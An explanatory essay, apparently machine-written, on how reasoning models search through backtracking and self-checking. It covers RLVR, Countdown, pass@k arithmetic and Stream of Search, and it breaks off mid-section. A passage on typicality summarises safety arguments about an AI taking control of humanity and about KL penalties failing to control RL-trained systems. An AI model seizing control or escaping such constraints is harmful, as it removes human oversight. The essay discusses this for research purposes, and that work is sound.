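# Backtracking and self-verification as search inside a model's reasoning

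## What it means for a model to search inside its own reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. In that working, it proposes partial solutions, tests them, drops some, and returns to an earlier point to try something else. Computer scientists call this search, and for decades they studied it in purpose-built programs that keep an explicit record of the possibilities. A reasoning model can search without such a program, by writing one continuous text from left to right.

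### How a language model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

To produce text by sampling, a computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this randomness, two runs on the same question can diverge at an early token and end at different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a low temperature the computer nearly always draws the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it draw less likely tokens more often.

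The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, which produces the base model. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the pretraining objective as minimising −Σ log p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁ … yₜ) over the training texts. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. This is fairly literal imitation, because a correct solution scores no better than a wrong one that appears just as often in the training texts. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a well-documented base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Not all of that text was written by humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

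A model asked for an immediate answer has to do all its work in the computation that produces a few tokens. Xiang and colleagues give the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, yet GPT-4o and Claude, leading models at the time, never got it right when answering immediately. A model told to think step by step can write out the factorising, cancelling and subtracting, and each line becomes input for the next. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. A reasoning trace, or trace, is one complete chain of thought, including its false starts, checks and revisions.

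Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they select demonstrations, which are questions paired with good responses, and train the model to predict the responses token by token, so this is also imitation training. But a demonstration shows the model only what its author wrote down. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that human-written responses often leave out the reflection and checking that produced them. Textbooks likewise print the finished proof and leave out the approaches that failed.

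Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the demonstration with the model's own attempts. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. The loop, as *ReSyn* (2026) sets it out, has three parts:

1. The model receives a question and samples a group of attempts at it.
2. An automatic checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
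3. An update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

In DeepSeek-R1's mathematics training, a checker compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. The team left out proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is right. Each attempt was scored relative to a group of attempts at the same problem, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct, it scores about +1.73 and the other three score about −0.58 each. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt is favoured. This kind of training therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes.

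The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can reach it by any reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a base model this way without first giving it demonstrations of reasoning. Its responses grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches, behaviour that can be compared to search.

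### Search in the classical sense

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown, adapted from a television game, is convenient for making the comparison exact, and researchers use it often. In the research version, the player receives a few numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on written-out searches. One of their examples is to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44.

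A state is a situation the solver can be in, here the set of numbers still available. A step combines two of these numbers with an operator and replaces them with the result. The search tree contains every state the solver could reach from the start, with a branch for each possible step. Four numbers give six pairs, and with four operators there are 24 possible first steps. The three numbers that remain allow 3 × 4 = 12 steps, and the last two allow 4, so the tree has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 complete paths. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the four-number game. The count uses each pair once per operator, so it includes 74 − 44 but not 44 − 74.

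A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. These steps compute 74 + 24 − 36 − 44, and a player can combine the numbers in any order. The 6 × 3 × 1 = 18 possible orders each have one suitable operator at every step, so at least 18 of the 1,152 paths succeed, or one in 64. A patient person would find a solution by hand.

Adding a fifth number to the puzzle raises the count to 46,080 paths. For six numbers, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives 30,965,760 ways to order the inputs, bracket them and choose the operators. This is a finer way of counting, which treats 44 − 74 and 74 − 44 as separate cases. The general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every instance in a manageable time as the number of inputs grows.

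Search methods differ in the order they visit the tree's states. Depth-first search follows one line to its end. If the line fails, the search backtracks, which means it returns to the most recent state that still has an untried step. Breadth-first search extends all the states at one level before going deeper, usually keeping only the most promising few. Both methods need a goal check, which tests whether the current state is the target.

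To decide which states are promising, a program uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Heuristics make search practical, but they sometimes cause it to miss the answer. One heuristic in Gandhi and colleagues' work takes the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. If the target is 18, the states {30, 12} and {98, 80} are both one subtraction away, but the heuristic puts the first at a distance of 24 and the second at 160. A program can also prune, which means discarding a state and everything below it. Qin and colleagues' depth-first program pruned any state whose distance was greater than the target, a rule that would discard both of these states.

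### Search by an outside program and search within a trace

A language model can take part in a search that another program runs. In this external search, the program stores the search tree and calls the model to suggest or judge steps. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Tree of Thoughts* and tested it on the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. At each state, their program prompted GPT-4 for possible next equations. It then prompted GPT-4 three times per candidate to rate the chance of still reaching 24 as sure, maybe or impossible, and kept the best five candidates for the next round. The system solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought.

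Those scores date from May 2023 and no longer show what models can do, but the failures are still instructive. In about 60% of the ordinary chains of thought, the numbers left after the first equation could no longer make 24, and the model continued anyway.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) divides such systems into a mechanism that proposes steps, one that evaluates partial solutions, a goal test, and a strategy for exploring the tree. It separates evaluation from goal testing because a state can look promising without being a solution. Monte Carlo tree search, used in game-playing programs, fits the same scheme. In its classic form, it evaluates a state by repeatedly playing the game from there to the end and recording the results. It runs more later trials on the branches with better results.

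In learned search, the model runs the whole search itself, in the text of a single trace. Gandhi and colleagues call this "intrinsic" search, and call search run by an outside program "extrinsic". An outside program keeps track of the search tree without error, but it follows a strategy fixed in advance. A model that searches in its own text can change its order of exploration from one problem to the next, and training can improve the way it searches. However, it has to do any arithmetic itself and reread what it has written to keep track of what it has tried.

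Another drawback is length. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the written-out search for a game with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens. Part of the computation needed to generate a text grows with the square of its length, so, as Qin and colleagues note, one long trace takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens.

### The same puzzle inside a trace

A trace for the instance above might run as follows. It ends with the operations that a breadth-first program found in Gandhi and colleagues' example after listing 30 intermediate states.

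| Text in the trace | Numbers available | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Try 74 − 24 = 50. | 36, 44, 50 | proposal |
| Then 44 − 36 = 8. | 50, 8 | proposal |
| 50 + 8 = 58, 50 − 8 = 42, 50 × 8 = 400, and 50 ÷ 8 is not whole. None of these is 18. | 50, 8 | check |
| Go back to 74, 24, 36, 44. | 74, 24, 36, 44 | backtrack |
| Try 74 − 44 = 30. | 24, 36, 30 | proposal |
| Then 36 − 24 = 12. | 30, 12 | proposal |
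| 30 − 12 = 18. | 18 | proposal |
| 18 is the target, and each number appears once. | 18 | goal check |

Backtracking in a language model differs from classical backtracking, in which a program restores an earlier state from memory. The model cannot erase what it has written, so it restates the earlier state and continues from there. The failed attempt stays in its context for the rest of the trace, which can help the model avoid repeating it.

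The choice of where to return also matters. Strict depth-first search would have gone back only one step, to 36, 44 and 50, and tried the other possibilities there. Jumping back to the start instead saved a lot of writing, because none of the 48 paths that begin with 74 − 24 = 50 reaches 18. But the jump would have missed the solution if it had been in that branch.

The check and the goal check are both instances of self-verification, a step in which the model tests a result it has already written. This step can produce two kinds of error. If the model had written 50 − 8 = 18 and accepted it, that false acceptance would have ended the trace with a wrong answer. The model would have made a false rejection if it had given up on 30 and 12, which were one step from a solution. The line 30 − 12 = 18 is also an answer proposal, a sentence that states a candidate answer at which the model could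 plausibly stop. The model itself, rather than an outside program, determines whether it stops there or continues checking.

### Counting repeated attempts

There is a cruder way to explore a tree, which is to sample many separate attempts and hope that one succeeds. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. An estimate from only k attempts per problem is noisy, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them. The formula, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still gives as the standard, is

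pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability of picking k failures.

In the Countdown instance, a solver that chose one of the 1,152 paths at random would succeed about once in 64 tries, a pass@1 of 1.6%. With 64 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (63/64)⁶⁴, or about 63%, even though it has no skill. A high pass@k at large k therefore shows that the model can produce a correct solution, but not that it can tell that solution from the failures, because an outside checker does that. This is why researchers disagree about what pass@k results show about the effect of reinforcement learning.

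Guo and colleagues argue that training on human demonstrations caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways", whereas rewarding only the answer leaves it free to find them. This argument combines two questions. The first is whether a trace of ordinary-looking proposals, checks and backtracks can reach solutions that a model trained only by imitation would not reach. The second is whether such a trace can reach solutions that a human would not find. If a small model learned to solve Countdown by searching, after failing to learn it from clean solutions, that would support a yes to the first question but have no bearing on the second.

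## How likely steps can add up to an unlikely solution

One reason to answer no to both questions is that imitation produces typical text. A base model learns to give high probability to what people usually write, and people rarely write down very novel solutions. On this view, a model trained on human text can recombine what people know but will hardly ever write something that surprises them. The reply is that a search can build a solution in stages. It can propose ordinary steps, discard the bad ones and build on the good ones, and the result may be something that no single attempt would have produced.

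### The argument from typicality

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the most careful version of the argument in a debate about safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, but its training pushes it to be indistinguishable from one.

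Cohen and Hutter's argument is about catastrophe, but it also applies to discovery. If no person would write a certain proof, a model that writes it is imitating people badly, and the proof becomes less likely as the model gets better at imitation.

Some evidence fits this account. Xiang and colleagues discuss results on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, where models without reasoning training wrote solutions about as long as the human ones. They attribute this to the models having learned to match the solutions in their training data. OpenAI's o1 models, an early series of reasoning models, also wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems, but far more on the hard ones. Length is a crude measure, though, because a long solution can still be unoriginal.

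In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the risks of AI, argues against the blunter claim that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only had to pick two primes, such as 61 and 53, and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to factorise it to predict what comes next. With very large primes, this is far harder than anything the author did. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper reports what an experiment showed, but the model has to predict it.

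These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not how far a real model will improve. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no reason to think that existing designs could predict that well with realistic amounts of data.

The examples also don't show that a model's output would be atypical of human text. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to predict that person's mistakes and makes the same mistakes on stage, although she is less error-prone than the character. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, applies the comparison to feelings: a model that learns to predict how Alice acts when angry can imitate her anger without being angry. But a better actress gives a more faithful performance, so a model could have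 abilities beyond any human's and still not display them while it only continues human text.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model is trained to do. In *o1 is a bad idea*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2024) objects that o1's training "rewards any pattern which results in better answers", whether or not a person would have written it. A commenter on the post calls human imitation a relatively safe training target and warns that the industry is moving away from it. In the same discussion, o1 is described as a move towards how chess programs can be trained, where a program can learn from the result of the game alone.

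Cohen and Hutter also treat reinforcement learning as a different case. A common safeguard penalises a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they conclude in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour, meaning one that weighs many hypotheses about that behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation therefore gives no assurance that a model trained with RLVR will stay typical.

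Even pure imitation may be able to make discoveries far from anything people have written, though its limits there are unclear. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) asks why it should fail to do so. People learn and discover things, so a good enough imitation of a person might too.

### What "unlikely" has to mean

Every long text is improbable as an exact string. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9 under the model, the whole trace has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. This applies to routine and brilliant solutions alike, so a solution doesn't count as unlikely just because its exact string is improbable.

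A more useful quantity is the chance of landing anywhere in the set of correct solutions. If S is the set of all texts that solve problem x, that chance is

P(S | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every text y in S.

For the random Countdown solver, this total was about 1/64, although any single path had a probability of 1/1,152. A solution is unlikely in the sense used here when this total is tiny for a single direct attempt. The total also depends on the solver, since an expert can routinely find a solution that a base model almost never finds.

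Search can raise the total probability of S without making any single trace probable. A clean derivation may have almost no chance of appearing on the first try, but S also contains a vast number of traces that start badly, abandon the bad start and eventually reach the solution. A base model gives these traces little probability because published solutions seldom include false starts. A model that has learned to search gives them much more, even if it is no better at guessing the next step.

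### What checking does to the odds

Yann LeCun has argued that small errors ruin long generated texts. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains it, each token a model samples can take the text a little further from the human writing the model was trained on. In a chess commentary, the model might wrongly write that the queen was captured. It then continues as if this were true, and later moves stop making sense.

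In the simplest version of this argument, each step has probability p of being right. If the solution needs n steps and the model corrects no mistakes, a single pass succeeds with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 10, that is one chance in ten billion.

Another commenter answers that people misread chess positions too, and then notice and fix the mistake. Suppose, then, that the solver runs a perfect check after every m steps and returns to the last good state whenever the check fails. A block of m steps passes with probability q = pᵐ. The average number of tries before a block passes is

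1·q + 2·(1 − q)q + 3·(1 − q)²q + … = 1/q = p⁻ᵐ

Each try costs m steps, and the solution contains n/m blocks. The expected number of proposed steps is therefore

(n/m) × m × p⁻ᵐ = n × p⁻ᵐ

For p = 0.1 and n = 10, the results are as follows.

| Steps between checks (m) | Chance that a block passes | Expected proposed steps | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
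| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |

In every row, the solver is equally likely to get the next step wrong. With m = 10, it checks only the finished answer, so it samples complete attempts until one is right. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the solution but exponentially with the number of steps between checks.

If the steps have different probabilities, reaching a solution through complete attempts takes n/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) steps on average. Checking after every step replaces the product with a sum and reduces the average to 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ. The saving is large only when the steps are hard. With n = 10 and p = 0.9 for every step, checking reduces the expected number of steps only from about 29 to about 11.

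A model can do all this within its own text. Xiang and colleagues point out that a model can carry out any tree search if it can stop an attempt early and resume from any state it has already visited. They add that tree search does not, in theory, create a new capability, because enough independent samples would reach the same solutions. In the table, for example, the first and last rows end at the same solution. But a solver that needs 10¹¹ steps cannot solve the problem in practice.

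The saving is modest for short problems. According to Xiang and colleagues, tree search was nearly four times as efficient as independent sampling in the Game of 24. That game takes three steps, so the formula gives a saving of p⁻², which is four when p = 0.5. The comparison is loose because the program did not search the way the formula assumes, but it suggests why a three-step puzzle cannot produce the enormous savings in the table.

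### When the arithmetic fails

The derivation treats each new try as an independent draw, but a model that gets a step wrong may get it wrong again for the same reason. Suppose p = 0.1 is an average over problems, and the model always gets the step right on one problem in ten and never on the other nine. Trying again would then gain nothing. The failed attempt also stays in the model's context, where it can make the model less likely to repeat the mistake or more likely to make a similar one.

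The derivation also assumes that every error is visible at the next check. In the Countdown trace, the first step, 74 − 24 = 50, was arithmetically correct but did not lead to a solution, and a solver can discover this only by exploring later steps. The problem itself therefore sets a lower limit on m, however often the solver checks. False acceptances and false rejections also change the result.

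For the search to be practical, no step can have a probability close to zero. If nine steps have p = 0.1 and the tenth has p = 0.000001, the expected number of attempts with a check after every step is 90 + 1,000,000, nearly all of them on the one rare step.

A step can be easy to state but rare, as in a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad that Xiang and colleagues discuss. A finite set of points lies in a plane, with no three on one line. A line turns clockwise about one of the points until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting point and line would make every point a pivot infinitely often.

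The answer is yes. The solver starts with a line that has roughly half of the points on each side, and this balance persists as the line turns from pivot to pivot. Every other point also has such a line through it, and at some moment the turning line is parallel to it. Two parallel lines that divide the points in the same way must coincide, so the turning line passes through the point.

The proof takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Xiang and colleagues report that most contestants tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points), while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The halving line is easy to draw, but little in the question suggests it, and its use becomes clear only after analyzing the rotation. This step has a small p and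 a large m, so checking each line of the argument would not have helped much in finding the solution.

### Easy steps in clusters, hard steps between them

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, modeled this mixture of easy and hard steps mathematically. Each state is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation, and each reasoning step leads from one state to another. The states form K clusters, with up to about M states in each. Steps within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation. A few hard steps, like applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another. Each hard step has a small probability proportional to a number ε.

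A chain of thought is then a random walk in which each step depends only on the current state. The walk moves quickly around its cluster but stays there for a long time before it finds a way out by chance. Physicists call such behaviour metastable, meaning that the system looks settled for long periods and then jumps.

The expected length of the walk follows from this picture. Only a few states in a cluster have a hard step leading out, so the walk spends about 1/M of its time at such a state. When it is there, it leaves with a probability of about ε. Leaving a cluster therefore takes about M/ε steps. For problems that need a number of hard steps proportional to K, Kim and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach the goal is about

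KM/ε,

leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. With K = 10, M = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁷, this comes to 10¹⁰ steps. The hard steps contribute a sum and not a product, as they do with frequent checking, because the walk does not start again from the beginning after each failure to get out.

Kim and colleagues then add a search that looks for the hard steps. It starts several walks from the same state and records the states they visit early on to estimate the cluster. It then lets the walks continue and marks as hard any step that leaves the cluster. The procedure uses no outside checker and rewards a step for leading somewhere new, much as some learning programs receive a bonus for exploring.

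Reinforcement learning can use these marks to make the hard steps more likely. Kim and colleagues prove that this raises ε almost to ε_max, the largest value for which their analysis holds, and so shortens the expected time to about KM/ε_max. If ε rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ in the example, the expected time falls from 10¹⁰ steps to 10⁸. The search takes about as long as solving one problem without it, so it saves time only on later problems. The probabilities of the easy steps hardly change, so the trained model still reasons mostly in the same ordinary steps but gets stuck less often. Kim and colleagues also show that a smaller model trained only on the moves between clusters needs a number of steps proportional to K, whatever the value of ε.

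Simply favouring every improbable step would not work, because clusters also contain improbable steps that lead nowhere new. Kim and colleagues prove a related limit for a harder task, in which the answer depends on which steps along a path were the hard ones. A learner that improves by following gradients, the usual way to train neural networks, cannot learn this task in a reasonable amount of time if it has access to only the path and its near surroundings. From close by, a step out of the cluster can look just like an unlikely step within it, and telling them apart requires wider exploration. The task becomes easy with access to the whole graph.

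These proofs describe an idealised system in which every step is valid, so there are no errors to detect, and the goal of the main task is known in advance. More importantly, Kim and colleagues assume that pretraining has already taught the model every possible step and its probability. Reinforcement learning then makes some of these steps more common but adds none. The result supports the idea that search can turn a rare success into a frequent one, but it leaves open whether search can supply a step that the base model lacks.

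### What the proposals and checks can cover

A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so in principle it can propose any step, but it will effectively never propose one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A commenter on Demski's post argues that backtracking relies heavily on the pretrained probabilities to choose the next step, and therefore doubts that o1 will stray far from human reasoning. The commenter makes a partial exception for mathematical proof, where there may eventually be enough training data to move a model far from where it started.

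The check has a similar limit. In a learned search, the same model proposes and checks steps, and it learned what a sound argument looks like from human text. This hardly matters when the check is a calculation, since 30 − 12 = 18 is true however the model learned to subtract. It matters more when the model estimates whether an unfinished line of reasoning is promising, because a model that shares people's sense of what is promising could drop an unusual line for the same reason people never pursued it.

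Older research on human thought helps to locate these limits. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described solving a problem as searching a problem space, which consists of the states a person can represent and the operations that lead from one to another. What a solver can find depends on this representation as well as on effort. In the Olympiad problem, a contestant who thought only in terms of convex hulls could search for hours without thinking of the halving line.

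The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that discovery needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the ones selected. In a reasoning trace, the model's proposals are the variations, its checks select among them, and the text already written keeps the results. By "blind" Campbell meant that the thinker does not know beforehand which variation will succeed. A model's proposals are far from random, because pretraining steers them towards steps that have worked for people. This raises p on familiar problems, but it can lower p below what a random guess would give when a problem needs an unfamiliar approach.

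In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden also distinguished between exploring a conceptual space, which means finding new things that its existing rules allow, and changing the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. Geometers explored Euclid's system for two thousand years before some gave up his axiom about parallel lines and obtained new geometries. All search in Countdown is exploration in Boden's sense, because the permitted operations never change.

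A model that searches in language is less confined than a Countdown program because it can propose changing the rules, for example by writing "suppose we drop this axiom". This makes Boden's boundary harder to draw for a language model, but it does not make the right change easy to find. The model still has to give that change a reasonable probability, and it may have to work within the new rules for a long time before any check shows whether they are worth keeping. So the formula n × p⁻ᵐ explains well how search could reach a distant solution by familiar moves, but it gives much less reason to expect new concepts.

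### Training the search itself

Xiang and colleagues suggest that training could improve how a model searches, and that this might produce new kinds of reasoning. They hypothesize that training a model to search internally is "an optimization over algorithms rather than specific outputs". Rewarding a direct answer makes that answer more likely. If the model searched for the answer, the reward also strengthens the habits that led to it, such as what to try first, when to check and how far to go back. These habits can carry over to problems with quite different answers.

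The proposed training builds on earlier work in which a model makes several attempts at a problem within one context and is rewarded only for the last. Earlier failures aren't penalized, so the model can use those attempts to gather information. If the model can also stop an attempt early and return to any previous state, the same training covers tree searches as well as repeated attempts from the start.

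A new search algorithm can use familiar steps in a new order. Depth-first and breadth-first search use the same steps in different orders, and one may find a solution long before the other. Training could in principle produce an order that no programmer has designed, and Xiang and colleagues think such an algorithm might solve classes of problems that hand-designed tree search cannot.

They were cautious about whether this had happened. In 2025, they reviewed the public evidence and found clear signs that learned search could be more efficient, but only weak evidence of novel reasoning that solved previously unsolvable classes of problems. In the small-scale experiments they examined, reinforcement learning had made models better at searching, but the models had not found a new search algorithm. They left open whether the cause was the choice of tasks, the pretraining data or the small scale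 of the experiments.

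## Teaching search by training on written-out attempts

A model can learn search by imitation only if the texts it imitates contain examples of search. Published solutions contain very few, so several research groups have written out full searches, including dead ends, and trained models on them with the same imitation method.

### What a published solution leaves out

For easy problems, a printed solution is a fair record of how someone solves the problem. A worked example in an algebra textbook goes through the steps in the order a student would take them, so a model that learns to continue the text also learns a method. Xiang and colleagues argue that this breaks down for hard problems, where the author explores first and writes afterwards. They represent the process as

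q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁ … sₙ, a)

Here q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the printed steps and a is the answer. The thoughts z₁ to z_K come between the question and the printed steps, and the solution's author leaves them out. Xiang and colleagues call these hidden thoughts the Meta-CoT, short for meta chain of thought.

The author composes the printed steps together, once the thinking is over, so the first step may depend on a plan that becomes clear to the reader only at the end. The probability of a printed solution is then a sum over everything the author might have thought:

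p(s₁ … sₙ, a | q) = Σ p(s₁ … sₙ, a | z₁ … z_K, q) · p(z₁ | q) · … · p(z_K | z₁ … z_K₋₁, q)

Each factor may be easy to predict, since one thought often suggests the next, and someone who knows the plan can write it up fairly easily. The sum is hard because a model that starts on s₁ immediately has to account for every line of thought that could have led there within the computation that produces a few tokens. Writing out the hidden thoughts would spare the model from working out the whole solution at once, just as a chain of thought spares it from working out the answer at once.

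Xiang and colleagues use the windmill problem, a 2011 Olympiad problem about a turning line, as their example. The proof with the halving line is easy to find online, but they note that hardly anyone discusses how the convex-hull attempts fail. A model trained on such pages may well learn that the halving line solves this problem without learning how anyone would come to think of it.

Another reason corrections are rare in print is that people who notice an error in an article they are writing delete it, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*.

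Xiang and colleagues claim only that pretraining text contains a limited amount of search, and how much it contains is an empirical question. They also accept that a large model can do part of the hidden thinking in its internal computation, so there is no sharp line between easy and hard problems. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues mathematically that reinforcement learning has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning in learning to backtrack efficiently.

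### Stream of Search

If missing thoughts are the problem, supplying them should help. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Countdown with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They used twelve search programs, each guided by one of two heuristics. The first heuristic was the sum-based distance described earlier. The second measured the distance to the target's factors, since a solver that reaches a factor may be able to finish with a multiplication. Each heuristic was used in one depth-first program and five breadth-first programs, which kept at most one, two, three, four, or five branches.

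The programs produced 500,000 searches, which Gandhi and colleagues recorded as text. They had made the programs weak on purpose, and only about 57% of the searches reached the target. The other traces were complete records of failed searches.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch, one on the search traces and the other on clean solutions to the same problems. Both models received the same number of training steps, although the search traces included only about 285,000 correct solutions and the clean data included 500,000. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. The search-trained model also solved 49.00% of problems whose targets never appeared in training.

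Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. A trace counted as correct if a correct path appeared anywhere in it, and successful traces visited 75 states on average, while a clean solution contains only one path. Whether the second model could catch up by sampling many short attempts is a separate question. Still, using the extra tries took some skill, and the model made only about two arithmetic errors per trace. Xiang and colleagues later found that its success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token count gave about the same improvement.

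The model did not just copy one program. Gandhi and colleagues compared the states it visited with those each program visited, and the closest match, to a depth-first program, scored only 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. But at this stage the model was slightly less successful than the programs were on average.

It did so after training on its own results, which Gandhi and colleagues tried in two ways. The first, called STaR, had the model attempt problems from the training set, kept 100,000 correct traces and fine-tuned the original model on them. Three rounds raised accuracy to 55.6%. The second, called APA, was a form of reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length. It reached 56.5%. Successful searches also shortened from 75 states to about 65. Under APA, arithmetic errors fell from 2.2 per trace to 0.7, so some of the gain probably came from better calculation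 rather than better search.

Gandhi and colleagues also collected 10,000 training problems that had gone unsolved when they made the dataset, and the improved models solved about 36% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the dataset has one search per problem. Only one of the twelve programs had been tried on each unsolved problem, and another might have solved it.

A second set of 10,000 problems is more informative because none of the twelve programs could solve any of them. The models solved about 4%, or roughly 400. Such problems exist because both heuristics can discard the only state that leads to the target. A model that combines the programs' strategies, or occasionally departs from them, can keep that state.

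These 400 problems are good evidence that a model can outdo the programs it learned from, but no evidence that it found anything ordinary methods couldn't. A program that tries all 1,152 paths will solve every solvable four-number game almost instantly. The twelve programs failed because Gandhi and colleagues had built them to search only part of the tree.

It is also unclear whether the model invented a strategy. After APA, the states it visited overlapped less with those visited by the twelve programs. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model might have discovered new heuristics, but a new mixture of the old strategies could also reduce the overlap.

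The main comparison is better evidence of what imitation can achieve than the unsolved problems are. Of two models of the same size, trained the same way to predict text, one solved twice as many problems because its training text included the search. So when a model trained on clean solutions fails to solve problems, the cause can be the training text rather than a limit of imitation. However, programs generated these search traces, and nobody has a comparable record of mathematicians' failed attempts.

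### From better planners to ordinary prose

In another experiment from 2024, Lehnert and colleagues used a much stronger demonstrator, A* search. A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost of getting there and the estimated cost still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the first solution it finds has the lowest cost. As Xiang and colleagues describe the work, some models learned to write out the A* search through a maze, with its states, costs and estimates, before giving the route, while others learned to give only the route.

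The models that wrote out the search did better at every scale of training. On small mazes, a model that gave only the route did about as well as the smaller of the searching models, but it fell behind as the mazes grew. This is what we would expect from the missing-thoughts argument, since a model can do a small search in its internal computation but not a large one. The drawback of writing out the search is that its length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the length of the route grows only in proportion.

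Unlike a maze or number puzzle, an argument in words has no states that a program can list, so demonstrations of search in mathematics have to come from another source. *ASTRO* (2025), by Joongwon Kim and colleagues, starts from Monte Carlo tree search. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), by Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, *ASTRO* turns the records of these searches into reasoning traces that include reflection and recovery from mistakes.

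Xiang and colleagues built some traces of this kind themselves. They chose a mathematics problem that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To estimate how promising a partial solution was, they had the model complete it 128 times and counted the correct answers. Building one search tree could use up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and take half an hour.

The resulting trace was also an odd example to train on because it backtracked far too often, sometimes even from partial solutions that had led to the right answer in every completion. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the bonus that Monte Carlo tree search gives for exploring less-visited branches. A simpler search, which always continued from the most promising state, produced a trace that read more naturally and backtracked mainly around a few key steps. A model that learns to imitate search traces also picks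 up the search program's quirks, including any that served the program's bookkeeping rather than helping to solve the problem.

### Errors followed by corrections

It takes less work to leave out the tree and add mistakes to correct solutions. Ye and colleagues did this with school-style word problems generated by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and the solver has to compute them in a workable order. The arithmetic is deliberately trivial. The typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

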